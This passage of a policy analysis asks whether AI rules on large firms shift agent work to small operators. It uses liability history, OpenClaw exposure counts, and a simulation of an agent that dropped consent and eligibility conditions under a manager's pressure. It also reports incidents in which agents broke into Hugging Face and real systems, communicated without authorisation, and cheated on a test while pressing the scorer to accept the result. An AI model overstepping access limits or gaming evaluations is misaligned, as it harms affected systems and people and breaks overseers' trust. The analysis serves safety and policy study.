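### When parent companies gained protection

A company can also keep dangerous work in a subsidiary, whose debts are normally not the parent's. A Superfund cleanup can easily cost more than a subsidiary is worth, since the 142 largest sites cost an average of $140 million each. Federal appeals courts used to disagree about when the parent had to pay the rest. Some held the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely could have. In 1998 the Supreme Court rejected those tests in *United States v. Bestfoods* and held that a parent was liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for example to defraud creditors, or had operated the polluting site itself.

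*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2018) compares regions where parent companies gained protection with regions where courts already protected them about as well. It uses EPA data on subsidiaries' plants from 1994 to 2003. Where parents gained protection, their subsidiaries put more toxic waste into the ground, for instance in landfills and underground wells. The paper reports an increase of 5.7% to 10.1%, but it calculates those figures by dividing its estimates by the average of a logarithm. The usual reading of the same estimates is an increase of about 4% to 8%. Plants with no parent company showed no change, so a local economic boom is an unlikely explanation.

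The subsidiaries made less effort to prevent pollution, but they did not produce more or employ more people. The chance that a plant reported improving its production process to cut pollution, for example with better controls, fell by 12% to 25%. Only about 5% of records had shown such improvements, so the drop was roughly one percentage point. Both changes were concentrated in subsidiaries with weaker finances, which were the least likely to be able to pay for a cleanup themselves.

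The ruling also reduced the legal risk of supervising subsidiaries, because ordinary oversight no longer made a parent liable. Under the earlier tests, oversight could count against a parent, much as the safety manuals counted against Standard Oil in the contractor case. If fear of being held liable for oversight had been keeping parents from improving safety, pollution should have fallen after 1998. It rose, so the prospect of having to pay for harm seems to have influenced parents more than that fear did.

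### Oil companies took the work back

Liability moved in the opposite direction in oil shipping. After the Exxon Valdez spill, the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 raised federal liability limits and let states set their own rules, and most coastal states chose unlimited liability. Independent carriers handled most domestic crude shipments then, so they were able to do the work.

According to Brooks, about 20 major oil companies nevertheless raised their own share of the crude shipped by water within the United States from 28.8% in 1989 to 62.2% in 1990 and around 67% from 1992 on. In Britain, where the law did not change, the majors' shipments rose by only 12% in 1990 and fell back the next year.

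Much of the jump in the majors' share must have come before President Bush signed the Act in August 1990. If the majors had kept their old share until then, they would have had to carry more than 100% of the crude for the rest of the year to reach 62.2%. Companies may have been reacting to the spill itself or to new state laws, or the shipping records may have changed. The Act more plausibly explains the slower rise in the majors' share of the US tanker fleet, from 31% in 1991 to 42% in 1996, as independent carriers cut their fleets faster than the majors did.

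None of these figures suggests that crude moved to small carriers with few assets. Tankers and barges also spilled less, between 0.3 and 1.4 million gallons a year from 1991 to 1996, compared with 2 to 7 million in most years of the 1980s. Oil companies that still hired independent carriers began to inspect the carriers' ships much more closely, which probably helped.

Some companies did try to limit what they could lose. Ashland sold its Great Lakes tankers because of the new laws. Exxon moved its shipping into a subsidiary, Sea-River, but denied that it was trying to avoid liability. Brooks counts subsidiaries as part of the majors, so his figures show that the majors kept the work but don't show whether they kept all the risk.

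### What decided the direction

Three conditions help explain why the outcomes differed: whether anyone could make the large firm pay, how soon the harm appeared, and whether small firms could do the work.

| Hazard | Could anyone make the large firm pay? | When did harm appear? | Could small firms do the work? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace disease | Less easily once another company did the work | Years or decades later | Apparently, in many industries | More small firms entered |
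| Toxic spills | Yes, for spills at its own plants | Usually at once | Yes | Small plants accounted for more of some spills, but their numbers hardly grew |
| Subsidiaries' ground pollution | Rarely after 1998 | Often years later | Subsidiaries already did it | Output stayed the same and care fell |
| Oil shipping | Yes, through state laws, courts and reputation | At once | Yes | Large firms took work back |

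Small firms could do at least some of the work in every case, so their ability to do it is not enough to make work move to them. Oil shipping and workplace disease differ both in whether the large firm could be reached and in how quickly the harm was seen, so these cases cannot show which matters more.

Applying the three conditions to agents is an inference by analogy. Victims can usually identify a bank that hires a freelancer, but they have no large firm to pursue when a customer hires the freelancer directly. The time it takes for harm to appear varies widely. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, but a security flaw that an agent writes into a client's software could stay hidden for years, and the freelancer may have gone out of business by then. Access to clients' systems is again the main limit on what small operators can do.

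A rule on large firms therefore seems most likely to displace work such as writing software, where mistakes can stay hidden and the contractor needs little access. A large firm that wants some distance from its agents could also run them through a subsidiary with few assets instead of using freelancers. If Akey and Appel's results apply here, the firm would then take less care even if the model, staff and tasks stayed the same.

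## How safely do individuals and small firms run agents?

Moving work from large firms to small operators makes it more dangerous only if the small operators run agents less safely. To measure the difference, researchers need to know how many agents each group runs and how much harm those agents do. They have a partial count of the agents that large firms run, and very little data of either kind on small operators.

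### Who runs agents

Large companies were quicker to buy ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's centrally managed product for workplaces. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) matched OpenAI's customer records to the accounts of US public companies. The median company with the product had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for companies without it. Among companies that had bought it, larger ones used it less per employee. The comparison covers only public companies, so it leaves out freelancers and small family firms, and it also excludes personal ChatGPT accounts. Most of the use was ordinary conversation with ChatGPT and didn't involve agents.

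OpenAI's records for Codex, its agent for coding and office work, are more relevant. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that 17.3% of active users on business and enterprise plans had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with fewer than 1% of those on personal plans. At a share of exactly 1%, personal users of Codex would still outnumber organisational ones if OpenAI had more than about 17 active personal users for each organisational user. The personal users who adopted Codex used it heavily, since it produced 16.5% of all the text that ChatGPT and Codex generated for personal accounts.

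Johnston and colleagues divide users by account type, which is a poor indicator of business size. This groups freelancers on personal plans with students, and two-person agencies on business plans with banks.

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools that developers had published by February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads in 16 months. Agents in general can therefore do more damage than they could in 2024. However, the download figures don't show whether a hobbyist or a bank downloaded a tool, or whether an agent ever used it. The figures also cover only about a fifth of the packages that contain the tools.

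*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who build agents and received 306 responses, 86 of them about systems in production or on trial. In 68% of those systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. That is far more supervision than MJ Rathbun got, but the survey probably missed people running an agent alone on a laptop. It recruited mainly through professional networks and events for agent builders, and at least 69% of the systems served hundreds of users or more, so it describes teams that build agents for other people. It also finished in November 2025, before OpenClaw took off.

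### Counting OpenClaw installations

OpenClaw offers the best view of agents outside such teams. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, tried to discourage beginners: "Most non-techies should not install this." Cruz, a researcher at the security firm Bitsight, quotes the warning in the study *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*.

Security firms cannot see every OpenClaw installation, but they can scan the internet for those whose control page is open to outside connections. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that these exposed installations rose from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week in late January 2026. The security-rating firm SecurityScorecard soon found over 40,000 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*), and its total later passed 135,000 (*More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*). The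 security blog CyberDesserts found 63,070 at the end of March (*What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, 2026). *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, gives a figure of about 500,000 for the same month.

| Exposed installations | When (2026) | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21,639 | 31 January | One day | Censys |
| More than 30,000 | 27 January to 8 February | Every distinct installation seen over 13 days | Cruz |
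| 40,214 | Early February | Installations at 28,663 internet addresses | Infosecurity Magazine |
| More than 135,000 | February | A later total from the same firm | *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* |
| 63,070 | 31 March | One day, using Censys data | CyberDesserts |
| About 500,000 | Late March | Installations that other reports called internet-facing | *ASTELD* |

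Much of the variation comes from timing, because OpenClaw was spreading so fast that counts taken a week apart could differ greatly. A running total also exceeds a one-day count because it includes installations that have since been shut down. Counting internet addresses gives a lower figure than counting installations, since several installations can share one address. Scanners also recognise the software in different ways, and CyberDesserts warns that two methods can differ by a factor of 1,000 on the same day. The figure of 500,000 is about eight times the Censys count from the same month, and it deserves less weight than the security firms' own counts because *ASTELD* repeats it from other reports.

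All of these counts leave out installations that accept connections only from the owner's machine or through a protected link, which are the safer ways to run OpenClaw. The scans therefore find only the careless operators, and nobody can say what share they make up without knowing the total number of installations. For example, 100,000 exposed installations would be half of 200,000 but only 5% of two million.

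Censys found that most exposed installations still required an access token, although Cruz found that OpenClaw accepted very weak ones. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports that outsiders could take over 35.4% of installations. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 63% were vulnerable, but also that outsiders could take over 12,812, which is only 32% of the 40,214 installations, or 45% of the addresses. The 35.4% figure therefore looks closer to the truth than 63%. SecurityScorecard linked 549 installations, or 1.4%, to earlier security breaches, but this doesn't prove that OpenClaw caused any of them.

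Sources disagree about whether OpenClaw's default settings exposed it to the internet, so it is unclear how much blame operators deserve. According to Censys, OpenClaw accepts only local connections unless the user changes a setting. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) reports that it was open to the internet unless the user restricted it. The software changed quickly, so both could have been true at different times. If the default was unsafe, the software maker shares the blame with careless operators.

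By 31 March the number of exposed installations was less than half SecurityScorecard's February total. CyberDesserts attributes the drop to security warnings and to operators tightening their settings. The real fall may have been smaller, because the two counts come from different firms and the February total may have built up over several days. Hiding the control page also doesn't reduce the agent's access to email, files and passwords. Interest in OpenClaw faded later in the year, and *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that development activity had fallen from its spring peak.

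### Whose installations were they?

Many of the exposed installations were on organisations' networks. Cruz matched internet addresses to their owners and found more installations in the technology sector than in any other, but that sector includes the cloud companies that rent a small server to anyone for about $5. Others were on the networks of healthcare, financial, insurance and government organisations. SecurityScorecard warns that employees and suppliers may install OpenClaw without approval, so some were probably shadow AI inside large organisations.

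The cloud addresses are harder to interpret. About half of the installations in the March count were on servers owned by Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, even though China had by then restricted OpenClaw at state bodies. Whoever rents a server from Tencent could be a student, a startup or an engineer at a large bank trying something out.

Scans of other self-hosted AI software also often fail to show who runs it. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) is a year-long study of exposed copies of Ollama, a program for running open-weight models. Only 43% of the addresses had a name record that helped to identify the owner, and 57% of those records pointed to cloud and hosting companies, so fewer than one in five addresses had a record pointing to anyone else.

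The OpenClaw scans are good evidence that tens of thousands of people set up powerful agents carelessly. But nobody has sorted the installations by who was running them or compared small operators with large ones, so the scans are poor evidence about small operators in particular.

### 1.5 million agents and 17,000 people

Counting agents can be as misleading as counting installations. Moltbook, a social network meant only for AI agents, opened in late January 2026 and had 1.5 million registered agents within days. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security firm Wiz, reports that only about 17,000 human owners were behind them, an average of 88 agents each.

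The average number of agents per owner is a poor guide to the typical owner, because Moltbook did not limit registrations. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reports that one researcher showed a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts. If one person had registered 500,000, the other owners would have averaged about 59 each. Some of the "agents" may not have been AI. Gal Nagli of Wiz wrote on the firm's blog that the site could not distinguish an AI from a person using a simple script, as Fortune (2026) reported. Dividing a number of incidents by 1.5 million would therefore make these agents look far safer than they were.

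Moltbook also shows that a small operator whose service becomes popular can hold many other people's keys and expose them by mistake. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said that his own OpenClaw agent had built the site without any human-written code. Wiz found that the site's database, which included access keys for the 1.5 million registered agents and more than 35,000 email addresses, was open to anyone on the internet.

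### An experiment with a small asset manager

*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how agents behave in a small firm. It simulates an invented Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff, no security team and a compliance consultant who comes in two days a month. The firm is licensed and regulated, so it falls between a small operator and a large deployer, but its day-to-day supervision is closer to a small operator's.

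In a simulation, Voroshilov asked an agent to email quarterly performance updates to clients. The agent could search a database of 415 made-up contacts, look up portfolios, read documents and send emails. It was supposed to write only to current clients who counted as professional investors and had agreed to marketing. In the main version of the database, 14 people met all three conditions. Using personal data for marketing without consent is a crime in Hong Kong, punishable by up to three years in prison.

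One version of the agent's instructions stated the three conditions in a sentence. The other described the agent's job only as helping the team with client communications and quarterly reporting. Whenever the agent said it had finished, a simulated manager complained that it had reached too few people. The strongest complaint included the line "I need a serious number by end of day." The manager never told the agent to ignore a condition, and if the agent asked whom to include, the manager left the decision to the agent.

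| Agent's instructions | Messages from the manager | Runs with too wide a search | Runs that contacted ineligible people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions written down | 0 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Conditions written down | 3 | 15 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Conditions written down | 6 | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Conditions missing | 6 | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Conditions missing, then all four controls added | 6 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

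The fair comparison is 4 of 15 against 13 of 15, because both groups received all six messages. If the written conditions had made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 400 experiments. The paper's abstract instead compares 13 of 15 with 2 of 15, which makes the contrast look stronger because the 2 of 15 figure is from the milder test with three messages.

The table leaves out mistakes caused by contradictory records. Even without pressure, about 10% of the people the agent emailed were ineligible because a duplicate record showed a different consent or investor status. A careful instruction would not have fixed the firm's messy database. In some runs the agent also made up to 50 clients' addresses visible to every recipient.

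In the worst run, the agent emailed 220 people, of whom at most 14 were eligible. Voroshilov writes that 94% of the recipients had not demonstrably consented, but elsewhere counts 131 without consent, or 60%. The 94% matches the share who were ineligible for any reason. The difference matters because the criminal penalty applies to marketing without consent, while some of the other ineligible recipients were ineligible only because the firm could not show that they were professional investors.

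Someone checking the emails one at a time would have missed the problem, since each was correctly written and only the choice of recipients was wrong. A large firm that has an employee approve every message could therefore miss this kind of error too. The reviewer would need to see the search that produced the list of recipients.

The agent didn't always drop the same condition. With one set of records, ignoring investor status would have raised the number of possible recipients from 14 to 94, and the agent ignored it but kept the consent rule. With another set, ignoring investor status would have added only 11 people, and the agent dropped the consent rule in all 15 runs. Voroshilov concludes that the legal importance of a condition didn't affect which one the agent dropped. The first result suggests otherwise, because dropping consent there would have produced 140 recipients instead of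 94. Either way, two firms with the same agent and the same instructions could break different laws because their records differ.

### Four cheap controls

Voroshilov then added four controls that need no security specialist:

1. The agent sees its task and conditions at every step, not only once at the start.
2. The search tool refuses searches that go beyond the conditions.
3. A log records what the agent was allowed to do and what it did.
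4. A check runs before each email and blocks it if the recipient is ineligible.

With all four controls in place, the agent contacted no ineligible people, and in 13 of 15 runs it reached all 14 eligible people. It usually took about 20 steps, compared with 12 to 127 in runs without controls.

Voroshilov also removed some of the controls. Without the limit on searches, the agent still searched too widely in 11 of 15 runs but never tried to email anyone ineligible. With the repeated instructions removed as well, it tried to email ineligible people 2 to 12 times per run, and the final check blocked every attempt. Those runs took roughly twice as many steps, and two of them reached no clients.

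The paper's claim that each control is sufficient by itself is too strong. The log doesn't change what the agent does, and Voroshilov never tested the search limit alone. The final check has the best support, because it worked even when the agent kept trying to get past the conditions.

The experiment has other limits. Voroshilov designed the firm, the records and the manager's messages, scored the results alone, and has a commercial interest in advising Hong Kong firms on AI governance. Nearly all the runs used one model, DeepSeek's deepseek-chat. Two shorter runs with OpenAI's GPT-4o also went wrong when the conditions were missing, but two runs are too few to estimate a failure rate, and Voroshilov did not test the controls on that model.

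The experiment's biggest gap for comparing small and large operators is that it includes no large firm. It shows that leaving the conditions out of an agent's instructions is dangerous. Voroshilov assumes that firms with few resources do this, which is plausible but unmeasured, and an employee at a bank can also write a vague instruction.

### Incidents at the largest AI companies

The best-documented serious incidents of 2026 happened at large developers. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had taken part in unauthorised communication. The agents found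 a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it.

An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

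Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that some of its own models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a search of 481 million transcripts identified four models that had reached the open internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and they ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its released products.

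Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But when its researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked. In October, the company disclosed further unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*.

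These cases show that size and expertise don't guarantee safety. But they come from developers, and several come from tests in which the agents had instructions to hack. A freelancer who uses an agent to reconcile invoices is doing something very different, and so is a bank. None of the cases shows how safely ordinary large deployers run their agents, yet those are the firms that a rule on deployers might push work away from.

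Large developers also find and publish more of their failures than small operators do. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants the companies to log them systematically. A small operator may keep no logs, and if it does keep them, nobody will search them. MJ Rathbun's behaviour became public because its target wrote about it.

Differences in reporting could make the group with fewer serious incidents appear to have more. Suppose large organisations publish half of their serious incidents and small operators publish 2%. If the public record contained 50 incidents at large organisations and 10 at small operators, the actual numbers would be 100 and 500. Comparing the danger per agent would also require a count of the agents each group ran.

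### Are small operators more dangerous per agent?

Nobody has shown that individuals and small firms run agents less safely than large organisations do. It is reasonable to expect them to take less care, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. But the OpenClaw scans mix small operators with employees of large organisations, and the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are weak evidence of how banks run agents.

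Voroshilov's results allow a rough calculation. If every small operator left the conditions out of its agent's instructions, and every large firm wrote them down but did nothing else, small operators' agents would contact ineligible people 3.25 times as often (13 runs for every 4). In the first worked example of total harm, migration cancelled the rule's benefit only if the harm per task after a move was more than 5.2 times the harm before it (k > 5.2). Even such an extreme difference between small and large operators would not reach that threshold if each breach did equal harm.

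Breaches are unlikely to do equal harm, though. The agent emailed at most 31 people in failed runs with written conditions, compared with 220 in the worst run without them. This difference would raise k, and large firms that also used the other controls would widen the gap further. But a bank's contact list could contain millions of people instead of 415, so one failure there could do more harm than thousands at small firms.

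Someone could adapt Voroshilov's design to compare the two groups directly, by collecting the instructions, permissions and checks that real banks and freelancers give their agents and testing them all on the same task, with the same model and data. That would measure the difference in care, but estimating the harm would still require knowing what each agent can access in practice.

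## Has any AI rule moved agents to small operators so far?

Nobody appears to have shown that an AI rule has moved agents from large firms to small operators. Most of the rules that could do so have not taken effect, and the EU's high-risk duties begin in December 2027. Two events in 2026 come closest to a test. In March, Chinese authorities restricted OpenClaw at state banks, state firms and government agencies, but individuals and start-ups could still run it. In June, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models from every customer for nearly three weeks. The withdrawal gives some evidence of how users respond when a rule removes a model they rely on.

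### Restrictions and subsidies in the same month

*China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (Bloomberg Law, 11 March 2026) reported that government agencies and state-owned firms, including the largest banks, had recently received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. The fuller text in The Star, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, reported that the notices varied in strictness. Some employees could not install the program on office computers or on personal phones that used the company's network, while others only needed approval first. Several institutions had to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal.

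The migration argument needs a rule that binds large, supervised deployers and leaves small ones alone. But local governments were also offering small operators incentives to use OpenClaw. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that Shenzhen's Longgang district drafted subsidies of up to 2 million yuan ($289,000) for OpenClaw applications. *China's OpenClaw boom* adds that the district wanted to attract one-person companies, and offered free accommodation, subsidised offices and up to 10 million yuan of equity investment for selected projects. A state-backed computing platform gave each OpenClaw user 10 million free tokens, the small pieces of text that providers use to measure and bill for model use.

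Even a sharp rise in small operators' share of agent work after March would be weak evidence of the restrictions' effect, because the subsidies were also pushing work toward small operators at the time.

The boom had also begun before the notices went out. Censys had counted more than 21,000 exposed installations worldwide by the end of January. On 6 March, according to the Chinese technology site TMTPost, people formed a long queue outside Tencent's building in Shenzhen for help installing the program. 虎嗅网's *OpenClaw 2.0发布难阻用户流失，龙虾之父困于浪潮* (2026) puts the peak after the notices, in mid-March, when weekly downloads from npm, a public library of JavaScript software, passed 1.5 million. Those downloads were worldwide, so they can't show whether adoption in China sped up after the notices.

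### Use fell after March

By September, weekly downloads had dropped back to their level before the boom. The registry where people share add-ons for OpenClaw kept growing, but its net increase slowed from about 340 add-ons a day to about 130. Xiong and Zhang counted 33,399 add-ons in March, 65,175 on 22 June and 68,096 on 14 July. Taipei Times (2026) reported in early April that people in China who had earned money installing OpenClaw were now earning it by removing it and recovering files it had deleted.

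Tencent will close QClaw, its agent for individuals, on 24 December. QClaw attracted millions of users within a week of its first tests, but many soon stopped using it, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯QClaw将停运，轰轰烈烈的全民养虾运动画上句号* (2026). Tencent is letting users move their data to WorkBuddy, an agent for workplaces and smaller firms. Those who accept will move from a consumer product to a business one, which is roughly the opposite of what the migration argument predicts.

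In September, Capelouto (2026) reported in *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* that the United States now has more OpenClaw installations than China. In March, China reportedly had more. Capelouto attributes the decline in China largely to the difficulty of setting up the software and the cost of tokens.

These figures make a large, lasting shift of OpenClaw work to small Chinese operators unlikely. They can't rule out a smaller shift, because use by small operators might have fallen further if state banks had been free to run the program. Nobody has published how many OpenClaw tasks state banks ran before March. The number may have been close to zero, since the banks had been experimenting for only a few weeks.

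The notices also restricted one product, OpenClaw, rather than agents in general. Alibaba and Baidu were already selling hosted versions that kept it off the user's computer, according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2026). A bank that needed an agent could more easily have asked for approval or bought a different agent than sent customer data to a one-person company in Longgang.

### Unapproved agents inside the firm

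The banks' own staff were probably the people most likely to evade the Chinese notices. QClaw ran on a user's computer and took instructions through the messaging app WeChat, so an employee could leave it running at home and send it work from a phone. Banning office installations would not prevent this, and the employee could get around a ban on the company's network by switching to mobile data.

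Such shadow AI is migration inside a firm. It may be more dangerous than hiring a freelancer, because an employee already has access to the bank's systems and can copy customer files to an agent that no colleague knows about. In the formula for total harm, k could therefore be higher for shadow AI than for work sent to an outsider.

Surveys could measure how often staff run agents against their employer's rules, but the results depend heavily on the wording. "Have you used an AI tool that your employer did not provide?" counts someone who once asked a chatbot to shorten an email along with someone whose agent can open client files, and it includes people whose employers have no rule. A useful survey would ask whether respondents had run an agent on work data against a rule they knew about, and would ask similar staff before and after the rule began. If 12% had done so before a ban and 15%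 afterwards, the ban could account for at most three percentage points, unless use would otherwise have fallen. Many respondents will also hesitate to admit breaking a rule. Surveys by security companies need extra caution because the companies sell the remedy and may question mainly their own customers.

### Nearly three weeks without Fable 5

The June order barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone but left its other models running, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so probably few customers had built much around it. Access began to return on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

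*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a post on a personal website, tracked the effect on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to hundreds of models. The table gives shares of the tokens users sent.

| Developer or model | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 23–29 June | Change from 9–15 June (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% | −3.1 |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% | +1.6 |
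| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% | −1.4 |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 22.1% | −2.4 |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.3% | −4.3 |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 10.6% | −2.6 |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% | +0.8 |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 6.7% | +6.7 |

The post concludes that Anthropic lost 3.1 percentage points after the withdrawal, mainly to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai. But MiniMax lost 4.3 points over the same weeks, although no government had withdrawn its models, so a change of three points may be ordinary turnover. Anthropic's traffic still grew by more than a fifth, from about 4.6 trillion tokens in the week before Fable 5 came out to 5.63 trillion in the last week of June, while the whole marketplace grew by a third.

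The timing suggests that Z.ai gained traffic because of its new model's release rather than the withdrawal. Traffic to the older GLM-5.1 fell from about 63 billion tokens a day to between 36 and 50 billion in the three days after 12 June, two of which were a weekend. It should have risen at once if users had rushed from Anthropic to Z.ai on 12 June. Traffic to Z.ai's models jumped on 16 June, when GLM-5.2 arrived on OpenRouter. The gain was also smaller than the table shows, because the weekly figures appear to leave out GLM-5.1. With both models included, Z.ai's share rose from about 2% to about 7%.

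Spending data from the payments company Ramp show no exodus either. *Anthropic 領跑美國企業 AI 應用市場 佔比逾四成* (方, 2026) reports that 43.5% of the American firms in Ramp's sample paid for Anthropic's products in July, up 1.1 points from June, while OpenAI gained 0.23 points. The sample covers more than 70,000 firms and leans towards smaller ones (IT之家, *7月美国AI消费*, 2026). A firm could keep paying Anthropic while moving some of its work elsewhere, and these figures would not capture that.

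The simplest explanation is that most customers kept using Anthropic's older models. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, reports that even after Fable 5 came back, it made up 8% of July spending in Ramp's breakdown, compared with 28% for Opus 4.8. How many customers waited is unknown, because customers who pause a project and customers who leave for good both show up as missing traffic.

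Programmers behave in much the same way when a developer retires an old model. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined 2,236 changes to open-source applications in which the programmer named the replacement model. Only 8% of the changes switched to another provider, while 16% added a second provider alongside the first. But a retired model usually has an obvious successor, so a retirement is less disruptive than an order that takes effect the same evening.

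None of these figures separates banks from freelancers, and the order took the models away from both. If a bank replaced Fable 5 with GLM-5.2, the agent would still belong to the bank. The episode therefore tests whether users can get around a restriction on a developer, but it provides little evidence about whether work moves between deployers.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses better data, OpenRouter records that track individual accounts from their first use of a model. A researcher with those records could see what accounts that used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June did next. Only 5.4% of accounts that tried a closed model on OpenRouter were still using it twelve weeks later, and only 4.8% of those that tried an open-weight model. Two weeks of heavy traffic to GLM-5.2 is therefore poor evidence of a lasting move.

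### Cheap models as a rival explanation

Falling prices alone could explain much of small operators' growth. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. On one PhD-level science test, the cost of scoring 75% fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

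The best open-weight models are not far behind the closed ones. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reports DeepSeek's estimate that its V4 model trailed the frontier by three to six months. Its V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5. By 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had become the leading open-weight model, a month after its weights became public, according to Raschka (December 2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

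Many users have already switched to open models. Closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025, although they cost $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). By mid-2026, Chinese open models alone had more than half, according to Asplund in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*. Gordon found Chinese models in the top four places in the week of the June order, so the shift was well under way before Fable 5 disappeared. Token counts exaggerate the shift because cheap models attract bulk work. Anthropic had only about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of its spending, according to Fortune (2026).

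OpenClaw's history also suggests that price matters to small operators. 虎嗅网 reports that when Anthropic stopped letting people run OpenClaw on an ordinary Claude subscription, the cost of using its models doubled and many core users left. Interest in OpenClaw was already fading, so the price rise may be only part of why they left.

Some people choose open-weight models to escape restrictions, but developers often set those restrictions themselves. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an internet forum for people who run their own models, found that members wanted privacy, control and low running costs. Some also objected to the safety filters on closed models. If a law made those filters stricter, more users might switch to open-weight models, though the study doesn't estimate how many.

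Few rules have applied to large deployers for long enough to move much work to small operators. Technology could therefore account for nearly all of small operators' growth so far, compared with roughly 30% of nonbanks' growth in mortgage lending.

Cheaper models could nevertheless make future rules push more work to small operators. In the earlier example, a large firm could do a task for $1 less than a freelancer, and a rule that required human checking added $2 to the firm's cost. Suppose 80 cents of the firm's advantage came from bulk discounts on model use. If model prices fall 13-fold, the discount shrinks to about 6 cents and the firm's total advantage to 26 cents, while the human check still costs $2. Under the rule, the freelancer's cost advantage then grows from $1.00 to $1.74 per task.

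### A study that could settle the question

The EU's high-risk duties could help separate the two explanations, although for deployers only the maximum fine changes with size. The EU normally counts a firm as medium-sized only if it has fewer than 250 employees. If the Act's lower fines apply only below that threshold, a firm with 240 employees and €40 million in turnover risks a fine of up to €1.2 million for breaking a deployer's duties, while one with 260 employees and the same turnover risks up to €15 million. Firms this similar should respond to falling prices in much the same way.

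A researcher could compare the two groups before and after the duties begin in December 2027 by counting the agent tasks each firm runs itself and those it buys from small contractors. The figures below are invented.

| Agent tasks per firm | Just under 250 employees | Just over 250 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Run by the firm, before | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Run by the firm, after | 1,500 | 1,300 |
| Bought from small contractors, before | 100 | 100 |
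| Bought from small contractors, after | 200 | 280 |

The larger firms' own use grew by 300 tasks instead of 500, so the higher fine kept 200 tasks out of those firms. Their purchases from contractors grew by 180 tasks instead of 100, so 80 of the 200 tasks reappeared at small operators (m = 40%). Someone who saw only that the larger firms' own use rose would conclude that no work had left. They would also attribute all 180 extra contractor tasks to the rule, when cheaper models accounted for 100 of them.

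This comparison isolates the effect of the larger fine. To estimate the effect of the duties themselves, the researcher could compare uses the duties cover, such as ranking job applicants, with uses they don't, such as reconciling invoices, within each firm. California's revenue threshold offers a second test from January 2027.

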